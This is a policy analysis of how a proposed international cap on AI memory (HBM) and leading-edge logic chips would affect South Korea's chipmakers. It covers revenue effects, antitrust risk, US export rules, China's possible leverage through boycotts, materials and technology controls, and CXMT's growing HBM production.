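A cap on HBM could easily increase South Korea's chip exports to China. HBM goes mainly to Taiwan, but the ordinary DRAM that replaced it would go partly to factories in China, where many of the phones and laptops that use it would be made. South Korea would then depend a little more on Chinese buyers, even if Beijing did nothing.

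Chinese cloud companies are less certain customers. Some cut their orders of server DRAM for 2027 early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and North American companies quickly took the chips, according to TrendForce figures cited by 권. That is good evidence that Samsung and SK Hynix can replace Chinese customers in a shortage. But a cap on AI chips would also mean fewer AI servers, which use a lot of ordinary DRAM. North American demand could weaken just as the extra DRAM arrived, and more of that DRAM would have to go into phones and PCs.

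### When a cap would raise revenue

Cutting the supply of HBM could increase revenue if buyers were willing to pay enough for what remained. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant e, cutting output to 80 percent of its former level multiplies the price by 0.8^(−1/e) and revenue by 0.8^(1−1/e).

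If e is 0.5, the price rises by 56 percent and revenue by 25 percent. If e is 2, the price rises by 12 percent and revenue falls by about 11 percent. Revenue stays the same when e is 1. As long as e stayed below 1, any cap on HBM would raise the makers' HBM revenue, and a tighter cap would raise it further, until the price got so high that buyers found alternatives.

The wafers freed by the cap would add to the supply of ordinary DRAM, so the cap would affect revenue from both HBM and ordinary DRAM. The table below shows how total DRAM revenue would change if the cap cut HBM by a fifth. It uses the earlier example of 100 wafers and prices of $3.70 a gigabit for HBM and $3.19 for ordinary DRAM. At those prices, HBM accounts for about 11 percent of DRAM revenue before the cap.

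| | Ordinary DRAM elasticity 0.5 | Ordinary DRAM elasticity 2 | Freed wafers left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM elasticity 0.5 | −2.7 percent | +5.8 percent | +2.9 percent |
| HBM elasticity 2 | −6.7 percent | +1.7 percent | −1.2 percent |

The price elasticity of demand for ordinary DRAM matters more than that for HBM. If demand for ordinary DRAM hardly responds to price, the additional 6.7 percent of supply pushes its price down by 12 percent, and the companies lose more on DDR5 than they gain on HBM. As a group, they would then do better to leave the wafers idle. Each company would still have an incentive to use them, because it would get all the income from its extra chips and bear only part of the loss from the lower price.

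These are small changes for an industry whose prices have multiplied within two years. A complete halt would be far more serious, freeing all 25 wafers and raising the supply of ordinary DRAM by a third. On the same assumptions, total DRAM revenue would fall by about 34 percent if the elasticity of demand for ordinary DRAM were 0.5, but rise by 2 percent if it were 2. The calculation also assumes demand for ordinary DRAM holds up, which is doubtful if companies stop building AI servers.

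The limits would affect Samsung and SK Hynix differently. According to *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* (Han, 2026), Samsung has gained more than SK Hynix from the rise in ordinary memory prices because SK Hynix concentrated on HBM and expanded its other DRAM business more slowly. A fall in DDR5 prices would therefore hurt Samsung more, while SK Hynix would have more idle stacking equipment.

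The difference may shrink soon. The research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung's share of HBM shipments to rise from 32 percent in 2026 to 40 percent in 2027, and SK Hynix's to fall from 47 to 39 percent (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). If that forecast is right, basing quotas on 2027 instead of 2026 would move 8 percent of the world's HBM from SK Hynix to Samsung.

### How buyers respond to the price of HBM

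Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the price elasticity of HBM demand, and it can't be estimated from recent sales because demand is growing so fast for other reasons that the growth hides any effect of price. For example, TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise by 122 percent in 2027 while shipments of AI chips rise by 54 percent.

A rough calculation suggests that demand for HBM is inelastic in the short run. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits. That much memory would cost about $3,850 at the average price for 2026 and $8,520 at the forecast price for 2027. If the accelerator sold for $40,000 (an invented but plausible price) and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the buyer would pay 12 percent more. Even if that reduced sales of accelerators, and therefore of HBM, by about 10 percent, the implied elasticity would be only about 0.14, because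 the price of HBM would have more than doubled.

Buyers can also put less HBM in each accelerator. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that designers are considering stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. The shorter stack costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit, because each stack needs its own base die, but less overall. TrendForce expects eight-die stacks to overtake twelve-die stacks in the second half of 2027. If every buyer switched solely because of price, the elasticity would rise to about 0.65, still below 1.

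Many designers want shorter stacks so that they can build more accelerators from the HBM they can get. A cap on HBM alone would therefore reduce computing power by a smaller percentage than it reduces memory. If a cap cut total HBM supply by 20 percent and every designer moved from twelve dies per stack to eight, manufacturers could build 20 percent more accelerators than before, though each would have a third less memory and be less useful for large AI models.

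Over several years demand would probably become more elastic, because engineers could design chips that need less HBM and cloud companies might run out of money for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND together will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. When an input takes up that much of a budget, a further price increase forces the buyer to cut back somewhere. A company with a fixed sum to spend on memory has an elasticity of 1, so scarcity would not raise its suppliers' revenue.

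The biggest buyers do not behave like companies near that limit. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because it was buying memory several years ahead, according to Sean. An elasticity below 1 is therefore the better guess for a moderate cap in its first few years, and the makers' HBM revenue would probably rise once they could renegotiate prices.

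### The antitrust risk

An agreement that cuts output and raises prices looks very much like a cartel. In 2005 Samsung and SK Hynix, then called Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. If the two companies agreed with Micron to make less HBM for the sake of AI safety, that motive would be no defence, and customers such as Nvidia and Google could sue for three times their losses.

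The companies would be much safer if governments imposed the cap, because American courts have been reluctant to punish companies for obeying a foreign state. In the best-known recent case, American buyers accused Chinese vitamin C makers of fixing prices and export volumes, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required it. The buyers won a jury verdict worth about $150 million after damages were tripled. In 2021 an appeals court threw out the case, accepting that the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws. But the case took 16 years, and during it the US Supreme Court ruled that courts are not bound to accept a foreign government's account of its own law.

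Seoul would therefore do well to set each company's quota by statute and publish it. The companies should not negotiate quotas or discuss prices with each other. An American law exempting the scheme would make it safer still, because most large HBM buyers are American. The "Chip Producers Alliance" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need this protection from the start, especially since it is modeled on OPEC.

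### Why a cap on Taiwanese logic would limit Korean HBM

An accelerator of a given design needs a fixed number of logic dies and HBM stacks. Extra stacks are useless without more logic dies, so the number of accelerators depends on whichever part is scarcer.

Suppose each accelerator needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC can make 20 million of the dies a year, enough for 10 million accelerators, but memory makers can supply only 72 million stacks, so the industry builds 9 million accelerators. If Taiwan then cut the output of logic dies by 20 percent, the industry could build only 8 million accelerators, and memory makers would have 8 million surplus stacks. South Korea would lose HBM sales even if it had not agreed to any limit itself. A 10 percent cut would leave Korean sales unchanged, because the remaining dies would still be enough for 9 million accelerators.

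Huawei has already faced this kind of limit as a buyer of HBM. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* (Li, Anderson and colleagues) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China's stock of 13 million HBM stacks was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make about 300,000 of them in 2026, but thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with enough HBM for all its logic dies.

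HBM appears to be the scarcer part outside China too, though not by much. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix's capacity to make the vertical connections in HBM to grow by 42 percent by the end of 2027, while the capacity to package HBM with processors grows by 83 percent. TSMC also lacks the capacity to accept every order. A small cut in Taiwanese logic output might therefore have no effect on Korean HBM sales, but a large one would certainly reduce them.

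Taiwan has two further ways to limit Korean HBM. TSMC joins HBM to processors through advanced packaging, which no other company offers on a comparable scale, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. TSMC also makes the base die that controls the flow of data in each of SK Hynix's HBM4 stacks. Samsung can make its own base dies, so it would be less exposed to a Taiwanese restriction on them. Both companies would still need TSMC's customers to buy the finished stacks.

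Which part governments cap also determines who earns more from the scarcity. If they cap HBM, accelerator makers compete for a limited number of stacks and the price of HBM rises. If they cap only logic, memory makers compete to supply a limited number of processors and the price of HBM falls, while TSMC and Nvidia can charge more. Once Taiwan and the United States had decided to limit AI chips, Korean memory makers would lose orders whether or not Seoul took part, so Seoul would have a financial reason to ask that the agreement count HBM as well.

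Shorter stacks are one exception to the fixed proportion, and AI processors that use no HBM are another. Samsung makes such processors for the American designer Groq. They keep their data in fast memory on the processor itself and suit running AI models better than training large ones. A cap that counted only HBM would not cover them.

### Samsung's contract chipmaking

Samsung is the only Korean company that makes leading-edge logic. Together, Samsung, Intel and all the other companies besides TSMC have less than a tenth of the market. Samsung's contract chipmaking business still loses money. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, expects it to make a profit in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 권.

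The main customers Son names are American. Samsung is to make Tesla's AI5 processor and then its successor, AI6. AI5 should add to revenue from the end of 2026. Samsung also expects more orders for Groq's chips, and orders for AMD's next generation of chips may follow from 2028. Samsung's own Exynos phone processor fills part of the remaining capacity. The company plans to do much of the new AI work at its plant in Taylor, Texas.

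Son's forecast does not include Chinese companies, though Samsung has served them in the past. In December 2019, Samsung and the Chinese internet company Baidu announced that Samsung would make Baidu's Kunlun AI processor. US controls have since made it difficult for any contract manufacturer to supply advanced AI processors to Chinese designers, so Samsung would lose little business in China from a cap on leading-edge logic.

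A limit on leading-edge logic could, however, cost Samsung most of its expected growth. A quota based on past output would hold TSMC at a high level and Samsung at a low one, just as Samsung was about to fill its new factory in Taylor, Texas. As with HBM, Samsung would prefer a quota based on capacity, or else on signed orders. If negotiators counted chips by where they were made, Taylor's output would count against the American quota, and Washington would have to choose between Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona. South Korea's quota would then affect only Samsung's domestic lines.

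The effect on Korea also depends on which chips the cap covers. A limit on AI accelerators would not affect Exynos, which is a phone processor. Tesla's chips are harder to classify, because Tesla designs them for AI work but puts many of them in cars. A limit on all leading-edge logic would cover both.

If Taiwan restricted TSMC and South Korea did not restrict Samsung, some of TSMC's customers would turn to Samsung. Son says that orders are already moving to Samsung and Intel because TSMC cannot meet demand. Samsung's gain would be modest at first, because it has few advanced lines and customers have to redesign a chip before another manufacturer can produce it. The extra orders would be unlikely to make up for a large fall in HBM sales.

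### Korean HBM and the US export rule

South Korea already faces one limit on HBM. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly urged Korean companies to supply their HBM to the United States and its allies instead of China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. Three months later the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting HBM sales to China.

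The December 2024 rule requires a licence to send HBM to China, and it covers HBM from Korean factories because they use American technology. Its speed threshold covers every HBM generation used in current accelerators. The rule exempts some slower HBM if a trusted company packages it with a processor under set conditions, but this exemption is of little use to a Chinese company that wants to stockpile HBM.

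China built up most of its stockpile of Samsung HBM in a last-minute rush. Li and colleagues put Samsung's reported deliveries at 11.4 million stacks, about 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement. A cap on production would be harder to pre-empt, because Samsung could ship its existing stock within a month but could not build a new production line in that time.

The restriction remains in place, although China has reportedly asked the United States in trade talks to relax it. If Washington agreed, Korean companies could sell HBM to Chinese accelerator makers again. Under an output cap, those sales would count against the same quota as sales to Nvidia. The companies would gain less from the reopening, since they could already sell their whole quota elsewhere.

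Korean HBM can still reach China legally inside a finished accelerator. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the rule no longer treats it as a separate item, and its export depends on the controls on the accelerator. The Trump administration has authorised licensed sales of some Nvidia accelerators, including the H200, which contains Korean HBM.

The administration has also approved a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips imported into the United States and then re-exported, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea faces mounting pressure from US AI chip tariffs*. The tariff is expected to cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X, both of which use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. It should have little direct effect on Korean suppliers, because most of the memory they export to the United States goes into American data centres, which are exempt.

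The HBM in H200s sold to China would be worth little compared with the rest of South Korea's chip trade with China. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, worth about $1,900 at the average price for 2026. In March, US officials considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, which would contain about $141 million of HBM. If ten companies each bought the maximum, the HBM would be worth $1.4 billion, less than two days' worth of South Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong in October 2026.

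## How far Beijing could press Korean chipmakers, and how far it needs them

Beijing's leverage over the Korean chipmakers is the harm it can do them minus what it would cost China. If a boycott of Korean memory cost Samsung and SK Hynix $5 billion and Chinese companies $4 billion, the leverage would be $1 billion. If the two figures were swapped, the leverage would be negative, and Beijing would probably not want to carry out the threat. A government that cared enough about an AI chip cap might still accept the loss, so the measure shows only how China's losses would compare with the Korean companies' losses.

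China can hurt the Korean chipmakers through competition law, security reviews, and licences for materials and technology. In late 2026, most of the serious measures would also hurt Chinese factories, because memory is scarce and China's own chipmakers cannot replace what South Korea supplies.

### The conditions on the Intel purchase

SK Hynix needed approval from China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, to buy Intel's NAND business. The authority approved the purchase in December 2021, 14 months after the companies signed the deal. The companies had to withdraw and refile their application when the first review was about to run out of time. According to Shanghai Metals Market's translation of the decision, *The General Administration of Market Supervision attached restrictive conditions* (2021), the authority found that the two businesses together held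 more than half of the Chinese market for data-centre drives, and it attached six conditions to the approval.

SK Hynix may not charge Chinese customers more for these drives than their average price in the 24 months before the decision. It must expand its output of the drives for five years and keep supplying "all products" to China on fair terms. It may not force customers to buy only from SK Hynix, and it may not agree with its main competitors in China on prices or output. It must also help another company enter the market, which SK Hynix told Asia Economy meant selling NAND to the newcomer, not handing over technology (*China Grants Conditional Approval for SK Hynix's Acquisition of Intel NAND Business*).

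Asia Economy reported that SK Hynix had to keep expanding production at the Dalian plant. That may be wrong, because the published decision does not mention Dalian and Asia Economy also mistook the decision's upper limit on prices for a minimum. But the authority also bound SK Hynix to commitments the company had submitted two weeks earlier, and those could name the plant.

On either reading, the duty to expand output would not clash with a cap on HBM or leading-edge logic, because it covers storage drives, which are built around NAND. A cap could still make the duty harder to meet by reducing the number of new AI servers, which need such drives. That problem should be brief, because the five years end on 22 December 2026. The duty is much harder to reconcile with American policy, because if it applies to Dalian, China has required SK Hynix to expand a plant that the US Commerce Department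 does not want expanded.

Two other conditions could matter more. The duty to supply "all products" might cover ordinary DRAM, and even HBM, because the authority examined the DRAM market in the case. If a producers' alliance restricted sales of ordinary memory to China, SK Hynix might have to break either the alliance's rules or the Chinese condition. US rules already bar it from selling HBM there, and Beijing does not seem to have punished it for complying. The ban on agreements with competitors is another reason for Seoul to set any quotas by law rather than let the companies negotiate them.

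The authority could easily accuse SK Hynix of breaking the price ceiling. In November 2026 a common NAND chip cost more than five times as much as a year earlier, so SK Hynix would probably struggle to show that its drives cost no more than in 2020 and 2021. It could reply that newer drives have no price from those years to compare with.

From 22 December SK Hynix may ask the authority to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until the authority agrees. Beijing could therefore grant, delay or refuse the request while governments negotiate a cap. Refusing would do China almost no harm, but it would also hurt SK Hynix much less than losing a plant or a market.

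### Price inquiries and security reviews

In 2018 the same authority opened an inquiry into DRAM prices, which had risen steeply. Officials visited Micron in May and then also investigated Samsung and SK Hynix. Competition Policy International put the possible fines at $800 million to $8 billion. That November, the head of the authority's anti-monopoly bureau said the inquiry had produced "massive evidence", but DatacenterDynamics noted that he presented none. Silicon UK's *China Finds ‘Massive Evidence’ Of DRAM Price-Fixing* reported a suspicion that Beijing might use the case as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

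Beijing does not appear to have fined anyone over its 2018 inquiry into memory prices. Prices collapsed in 2019, which removed the grounds for the original complaint. They have since risen far more steeply than they did before the inquiry, so Beijing could easily justify a new one.

A fine would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix, but they could afford it. Chinese law sets fines for price-fixing at 1 to 10 percent of a year's sales. If the two companies sold $200 billion of memory in China in a year (a round figure for illustration), and officials counted only those sales, the fines would total $2 billion to $20 billion. SK Hynix alone made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

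China used a different tool against Micron. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced, without giving technical details, that Micron's products had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron estimated that the ban put at risk about half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, or more than a tenth of its total revenue.

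The ban did China little harm because Samsung and SK Hynix sold the same kinds of memory, though Washington reportedly asked Seoul to keep them from filling the gap. Beijing would find it much harder to ban both Korean companies. Together with Micron, they took 87.6 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, so a Chinese telecoms company that could buy from none of the three would have to rely on CXMT and a few much smaller makers.

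Beijing could instead ban chips from only one of the two companies. SK Hynix would be the natural target in a dispute over a cap, because it has been the largest maker of HBM. Its share of DRAM revenue is about the same as Micron's, and Samsung would gladly take its customers. But Samsung had almost no spare DRAM in September 2026, so even this narrower ban would have left some Chinese buyers short.

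### Rare earths and other materials

Boycotts and fines affect what Korean companies earn in China, but controls on materials could stop production in Korea itself, including the HBM lines. South Korea got 47.5 percent of its rare-earth inputs from China in 2024, according to *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Chipmakers use rare earths in polishing compounds and in the coatings that protect etching machines.

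Chinese exporters of rare earths need a licence for each shipment and must disclose the quantity and the customer. ITIF argues that this lets Beijing trace where its materials go and punish manufacturers that supply its rivals. Officials could also delay licences for shipments to a Korean maker of polishing compounds without announcing any sanction, much as the US Commerce Department held up the machines for Dalian without refusing them.

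China first restricted gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023. Memory makers use little of either, so those controls mattered more to manufacturers of radar, power and optical chips. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced a broader rule, under which it would review case by case any rare earths meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory with at least 256 layers. Samsung's 286-layer NAND would have met that threshold, but HBM would not, because makers do not build up DRAM cells in layers as they do NAND.

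In November, as part of a truce with Washington, Beijing suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026. The April licences stayed in place. A suspension with an end date is useful to Beijing because it can threaten to bring the rule back without writing a new one.

A complete cutoff of materials would hurt the Korean chipmakers more than anything else China could do, but it would be among the most damaging options for China too. Korean fabs make much of the memory that Chinese factories use, so those factories would also run short, probably after a few months, when stocks ran out. The cutoff would reduce world HBM output more sharply than most caps would. Beijing could limit the harm to its own factories by refusing licences only for materials used to make HBM, if it could identify them, because US rules already keep that HBM out of China.

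South Korea's dependence on Chinese materials should fall. The government wants to cut China's share of imports of key industrial materials from 70 to 50 percent by 2030, and ITIF reports that Seoul has pledged more than 55 trillion won (about $37.9 billion) to help. A cap agreed in the next year or two would come too early to benefit much from this.

### The draft rule on memory technology

China may soon control the export of technology that the Korean companies want for their next NAND chips. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 of them and require licences for the other 26. Public comment ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register covered deals in advance since 16 October.

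Memory comes under the heading of AI chip design. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) reports that any NAND or DRAM design would need a licence if it bonds wafers, transfers at least 1.5 gigabits per second per connection, or stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. Provincial officials would have 30 working days to decide on an application. The rule would cover designs and know-how, but not memory chips or finished drives.

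The wafer-bonding test matters most for South Korea. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then joins the two. Samsung plans to use elements of this method in its next generation of NAND, which will have more than 400 layers, and SK Hynix will bond wafers for the first time in a 375-layer product. DIGITIMES's *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (2026) reports industry worries that the draft could disrupt the patent licences both companies have reportedly signed with YMTC.

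The harm would depend on what the companies need from YMTC. Anyone can read a published patent, and a licence mainly protects the user from being sued. If Beijing blocked the licences, Samsung could still develop the process itself but would risk lawsuits, above all in China. Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the US have their own bonding method, so YMTC's is not the only one. If the companies also need YMTC's unpublished know-how, a refusal could delay them more.

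Beijing would lose only YMTC's licence fees, so this leverage would cost it little. But it affects NAND memory, which AI accelerators do not contain. The Commerce Ministry insists that the draft "does not target any specific country, region or entity". The US Senate's version of the MATCH Act could penalise the same licences, so Samsung and SK Hynix may have reason to avoid depending on them whatever Beijing decides.

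### What a boycott would cost China

문 reports that China bought more from South Korea than from any other country in every month from April to September 2026. Taiwan had been first from January to March. China's imports of Korean goods in the first nine months were worth 75.1 percent more than a year earlier. Much of that growth came from higher memory prices. That Chinese buyers will pay Samsung nearly four times last year's price is evidence that they need the chips badly and can't easily switch to CXMT.

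CXMT is still small compared with what it would have to replace. Its revenue was 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $38 billion, or roughly one-sixth of what China spent on all Korean goods in the same months.

The three Korean plants are also a large part of China's memory industry. CXMT's main fabs can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant can process up to 200,000. If the Xi'an and Dalian plants still make the shares of their owners' NAND that TrendForce estimated for 2025, together they make 16 to 19 percent of the world's NAND, compared with 14 percent for YMTC.

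If Beijing closed the plants, China would lose a large supply of memory chips and thousands of jobs, including 11,333 at SK Hynix. Seizing them would probably not help for long, because Washington would stop the supply of American parts and the plants would soon have trouble running. Beijing could instead use safety inspections, customs delays or slow visas for Korean engineers to disrupt a plant without closing it, which would do China less damage.

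China's leverage depends on the state of the memory market. The boycott in the earlier example covers 40 percent of the chips that South Korea sends to mainland China and Hong Kong, or about $9.8 billion a month. By a rough calculation, the Korean companies would lose about $3.2 billion a month in a shortage and $4.2 billion in a glut that halved prices.

We assume that Chinese buyers could replace half of the missing chips at a 20 percent premium in a shortage, and 90 percent at a 5 percent premium in a glut. We also assume that each dollar's worth of memory they could not replace would cost them a dollar in wages and profits, because they could not sell unfinished phones and servers.

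| Monthly result of the boycott | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to Korean companies | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Loss to Chinese companies | $5.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Beijing's leverage | −$2.7 billion | +$3.5 billion |

The percentages are invented, and other values would change the size of the results. In a shortage, Beijing's leverage would be negative unless Chinese buyers could replace more than about 84 percent of the missing chips. Forecasters expect ordinary memory prices to start falling in 2027, so a threat that would be foolish for Beijing in December 2026 could become attractive within a year or two.

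### How fast CXMT and YMTC are replacing Korean supply

China's own memory makers could also make a boycott cheaper, even without a glut. 권 gives these TrendForce figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| | Share of world DRAM revenue | Share of world NAND, by bits shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 39.4 percent | 25 percent |
| SK Hynix | 24.9 percent | 22 percent |
| Micron | 23.3 percent | Below YMTC |
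| CXMT | 9.5 percent | None |
| YMTC | None | 14 percent |

YMTC has passed Micron to become the third-largest NAND maker, according to *CXMT 이어 YMTC까지… 삼전닉스 맹추격하는 중국 메모리의 공포* (반, 2026), while CXMT remains well behind Micron in DRAM. In China, YMTC already sells more NAND than Samsung. YMTC's main products have 160 and 232 layers, but it also makes small quantities with 294 and plans to go beyond 300. Samsung is introducing 286 layers at Xi'an, and SK Hynix reportedly has permission to make NAND with no more than 240 at Dalian (권).

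China would thus find it much easier to boycott Korean NAND than Korean DRAM, and a NAND boycott would do the most harm to the Xi'an and Dalian plants.

US controls slow both CXMT and YMTC. CXMT cannot buy the EUV machines that Samsung and SK Hynix use for their newest DRAM. YMTC is on the Entity List, a US register of companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. In response, it is trying to raise the share of Chinese-made equipment in its new production to as much as 70 percent, according to *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격* (임, 2026). If it succeeds, further US controls will slow it less.

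For now both companies sell mostly in China, and an industry source told 권 that they were busy just meeting demand there. The researcher 김양팽 does not expect China's growing self-sufficiency to seriously threaten Korean exports, because demand for chips is still rising. His argument would be weaker under a cap that slowed the building of AI data centres, since Chinese and Korean companies would then compete for fewer orders.

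ITIF is more pessimistic. It expects Korean companies to lose their Chinese customers much as foreign makers of solar panels and telecoms equipment did once Chinese competitors matured. Unlike with solar panels, US controls restrict the machines needed to make memory, but the NAND figures already fit ITIF's prediction.

### CXMT's first HBM

China's AI chip designers have relied on stockpiled HBM, but the Chinese firm CXMT is now starting to make HBM. It sent Huawei samples of HBM3, an earlier generation, as Zuhair reported in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei*. By August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in many existing accelerators, and in October it supplied samples to the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

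Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT would begin regular production even though as few as 20 percent of its chips were usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At 25 percent, CXMT needs about 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of usable chips.

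HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If that ratio reflects the established makers' yields, CXMT, with its lower yields, gives up about eight gigabits of ordinary DRAM for each gigabit of HBM3E it makes. The company would be unlikely to accept that loss if its customers could buy HBM elsewhere. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to start production to China's memory shortage.

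China therefore has to choose between making more HBM and making more ordinary memory. Every wafer that CXMT uses for HBM makes Chinese AI companies less dependent on foreign memory, but it leaves phone and PC makers more dependent on Samsung and SK Hynix. A rapid expansion of HBM would temporarily weaken Beijing's bargaining position in ordinary memory.

SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT, according to The Investor. That gap is shorter than the three to four years AI Frontiers estimated, but it compares SK Hynix's mass production with a small and wasteful start at CXMT. Samsung and SK Hynix have since moved on to HBM4 and sent customers samples of HBM4E in May and June 2026. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, though Huawei was shipping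 its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. CXMT plans to expand production in 2027.

### A cap that left China out

Seoul would probably worry more about CXMT growing outside a cap than about any punishment from Beijing. Samsung and SK Hynix could pay a fine out of a few months' profit, and they could win back customers after a boycott. But if CXMT learned to make good HBM during the cap, it would still be a competitor after the cap ended.

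Suppose an alliance without China froze its members' HBM output at 97 units a year, while Chinese makers started at 3 units and doubled output every year. China would make 24 units after three years, a fifth of the world total. After five years it would make 96, about as much as the members combined.

CXMT would find it hard to keep doubling for that long. Samsung and SK Hynix alone can put HBM's vertical connections into about 380,000 wafers a month, which is more wafers than CXMT's main fabs can process in total. CXMT would need new fabs, and many of the machines for them would come from countries in the alliance. The first few doublings would be much easier because they would come partly from better yields. Raising the yield from 25 to 70 percent would nearly triple CXMT's HBM output without any extra wafers.

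South Korea would lose little at first, since US rules already keep its HBM out of China. Its losses would grow if CXMT began to export. A cap would raise the price of HBM, and accelerator makers outside China that could not get enough from Korea would be tempted to buy from CXMT. Seoul would therefore have good reason to insist that members of the cap refuse HBM, and accelerators containing it, from countries outside the cap.

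A cap would also put some pressure on CXMT. Samsung and SK Hynix would use their spare HBM wafers to make ordinary DRAM, and the extra supply would lower prices in the market where CXMT earns nearly all its money. That could slow its investment in HBM, although state support might make up for the lost profits.

The risk to Seoul would be greatest if the cap also restricted research, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. Samsung and SK Hynix would then have to stop at HBM4E or whatever generation the members allowed, giving CXMT a fixed target to catch up to. A limit on output alone would let the Korean companies keep improving their HBM.

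CXMT's growth would also strengthen Beijing's other threats. As CXMT made more DRAM, China would lose less from a boycott of Korean memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix would have fewer Chinese customers to win back afterwards. Seoul could reduce the danger by asking for tight controls on HBM equipment going to countries outside the cap, and for a clause that raised South Korea's quota if Chinese output passed an agreed level.

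## How Seoul has answered earlier requests to restrict chips

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly asked South Korea to help restrict China's access to chips. Seoul has usually let its companies obey US rules, put off adopting similar rules of its own, and asked Washington for better terms. Almost all of the US requests were about sales to China, not about how much Korean companies produce. The exception is a dispute in late 2026 over South Korea's planned chip plants, in which Seoul has so far refused to change its plans.

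### The four-party chip group

Around March 2022 the US government proposed a supply-chain group of the United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which newspapers called "Chip 4" or "Fab 4". It wanted Seoul's answer by the end of August. Asia Business Daily's *US Asks South Korea for Response on Joining 'Chip 4 Alliance'* reported that Japan and Taiwan had already responded favourably. It linked Seoul's delay partly to Taiwan's participation, since China does not recognise Taiwan as a country.

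In August Seoul agreed to attend a preliminary meeting of the "Chip 4" group. The journalist Park reported that President Yoon Suk-yeol told the public not to worry and said the decision would be based on the national interest. The industry minister, Lee Chang-yang, said the government had no plan to form an exclusive group (Lokmat Times). Korea Daily's *Korea joining 'Chip 4' meeting despite Beijing's opposition* reports that Lee accepted that China might retaliate but thought whether it did would depend on the details.

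The foreign minister, Park Jin, took the same message to his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, saying the decision "was not meant to exclude or target any specific country" (Korea Daily, *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao*, 2022). He added that South Korea's trade ties with China would make excluding it difficult in practice (Asia Business Daily). Samsung was also worried. The head of its chip business, Kyung Kye-hyun, said the company had asked that South Korea seek China's understanding before any negotiations (Taipei Times, 2022).

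Seoul then kept its participation low-key. It sent its representative in Taipei to the preliminary meeting in September 2022 and an official from the same mission to the first full meeting in February 2023 (Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest*). The full meeting was an hour-long video call that focused on an early warning system for chip supplies, according to Taipei Times (2023). No companies took part, and export controls were not on the agenda (*Fab 4 hold video meeting* (2023)).

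China does not appear to have punished South Korea for joining. But the group had asked its members for little more than information, so Seoul's willingness to attend a US-led meeting over Beijing's objections does not show that it will accept a restriction.

### Micron's lost customers

Washington's next request was more specific. In April 2023, while China was still reviewing Micron's products, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from selling Chinese customers the memory that Micron might soon be unable to supply.

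After China announced its ban in May, Jang Young-jin, a South Korean vice industry minister, said it was up to the companies to decide what to do. Seoul had thus neither refused the request nor told the companies to comply.

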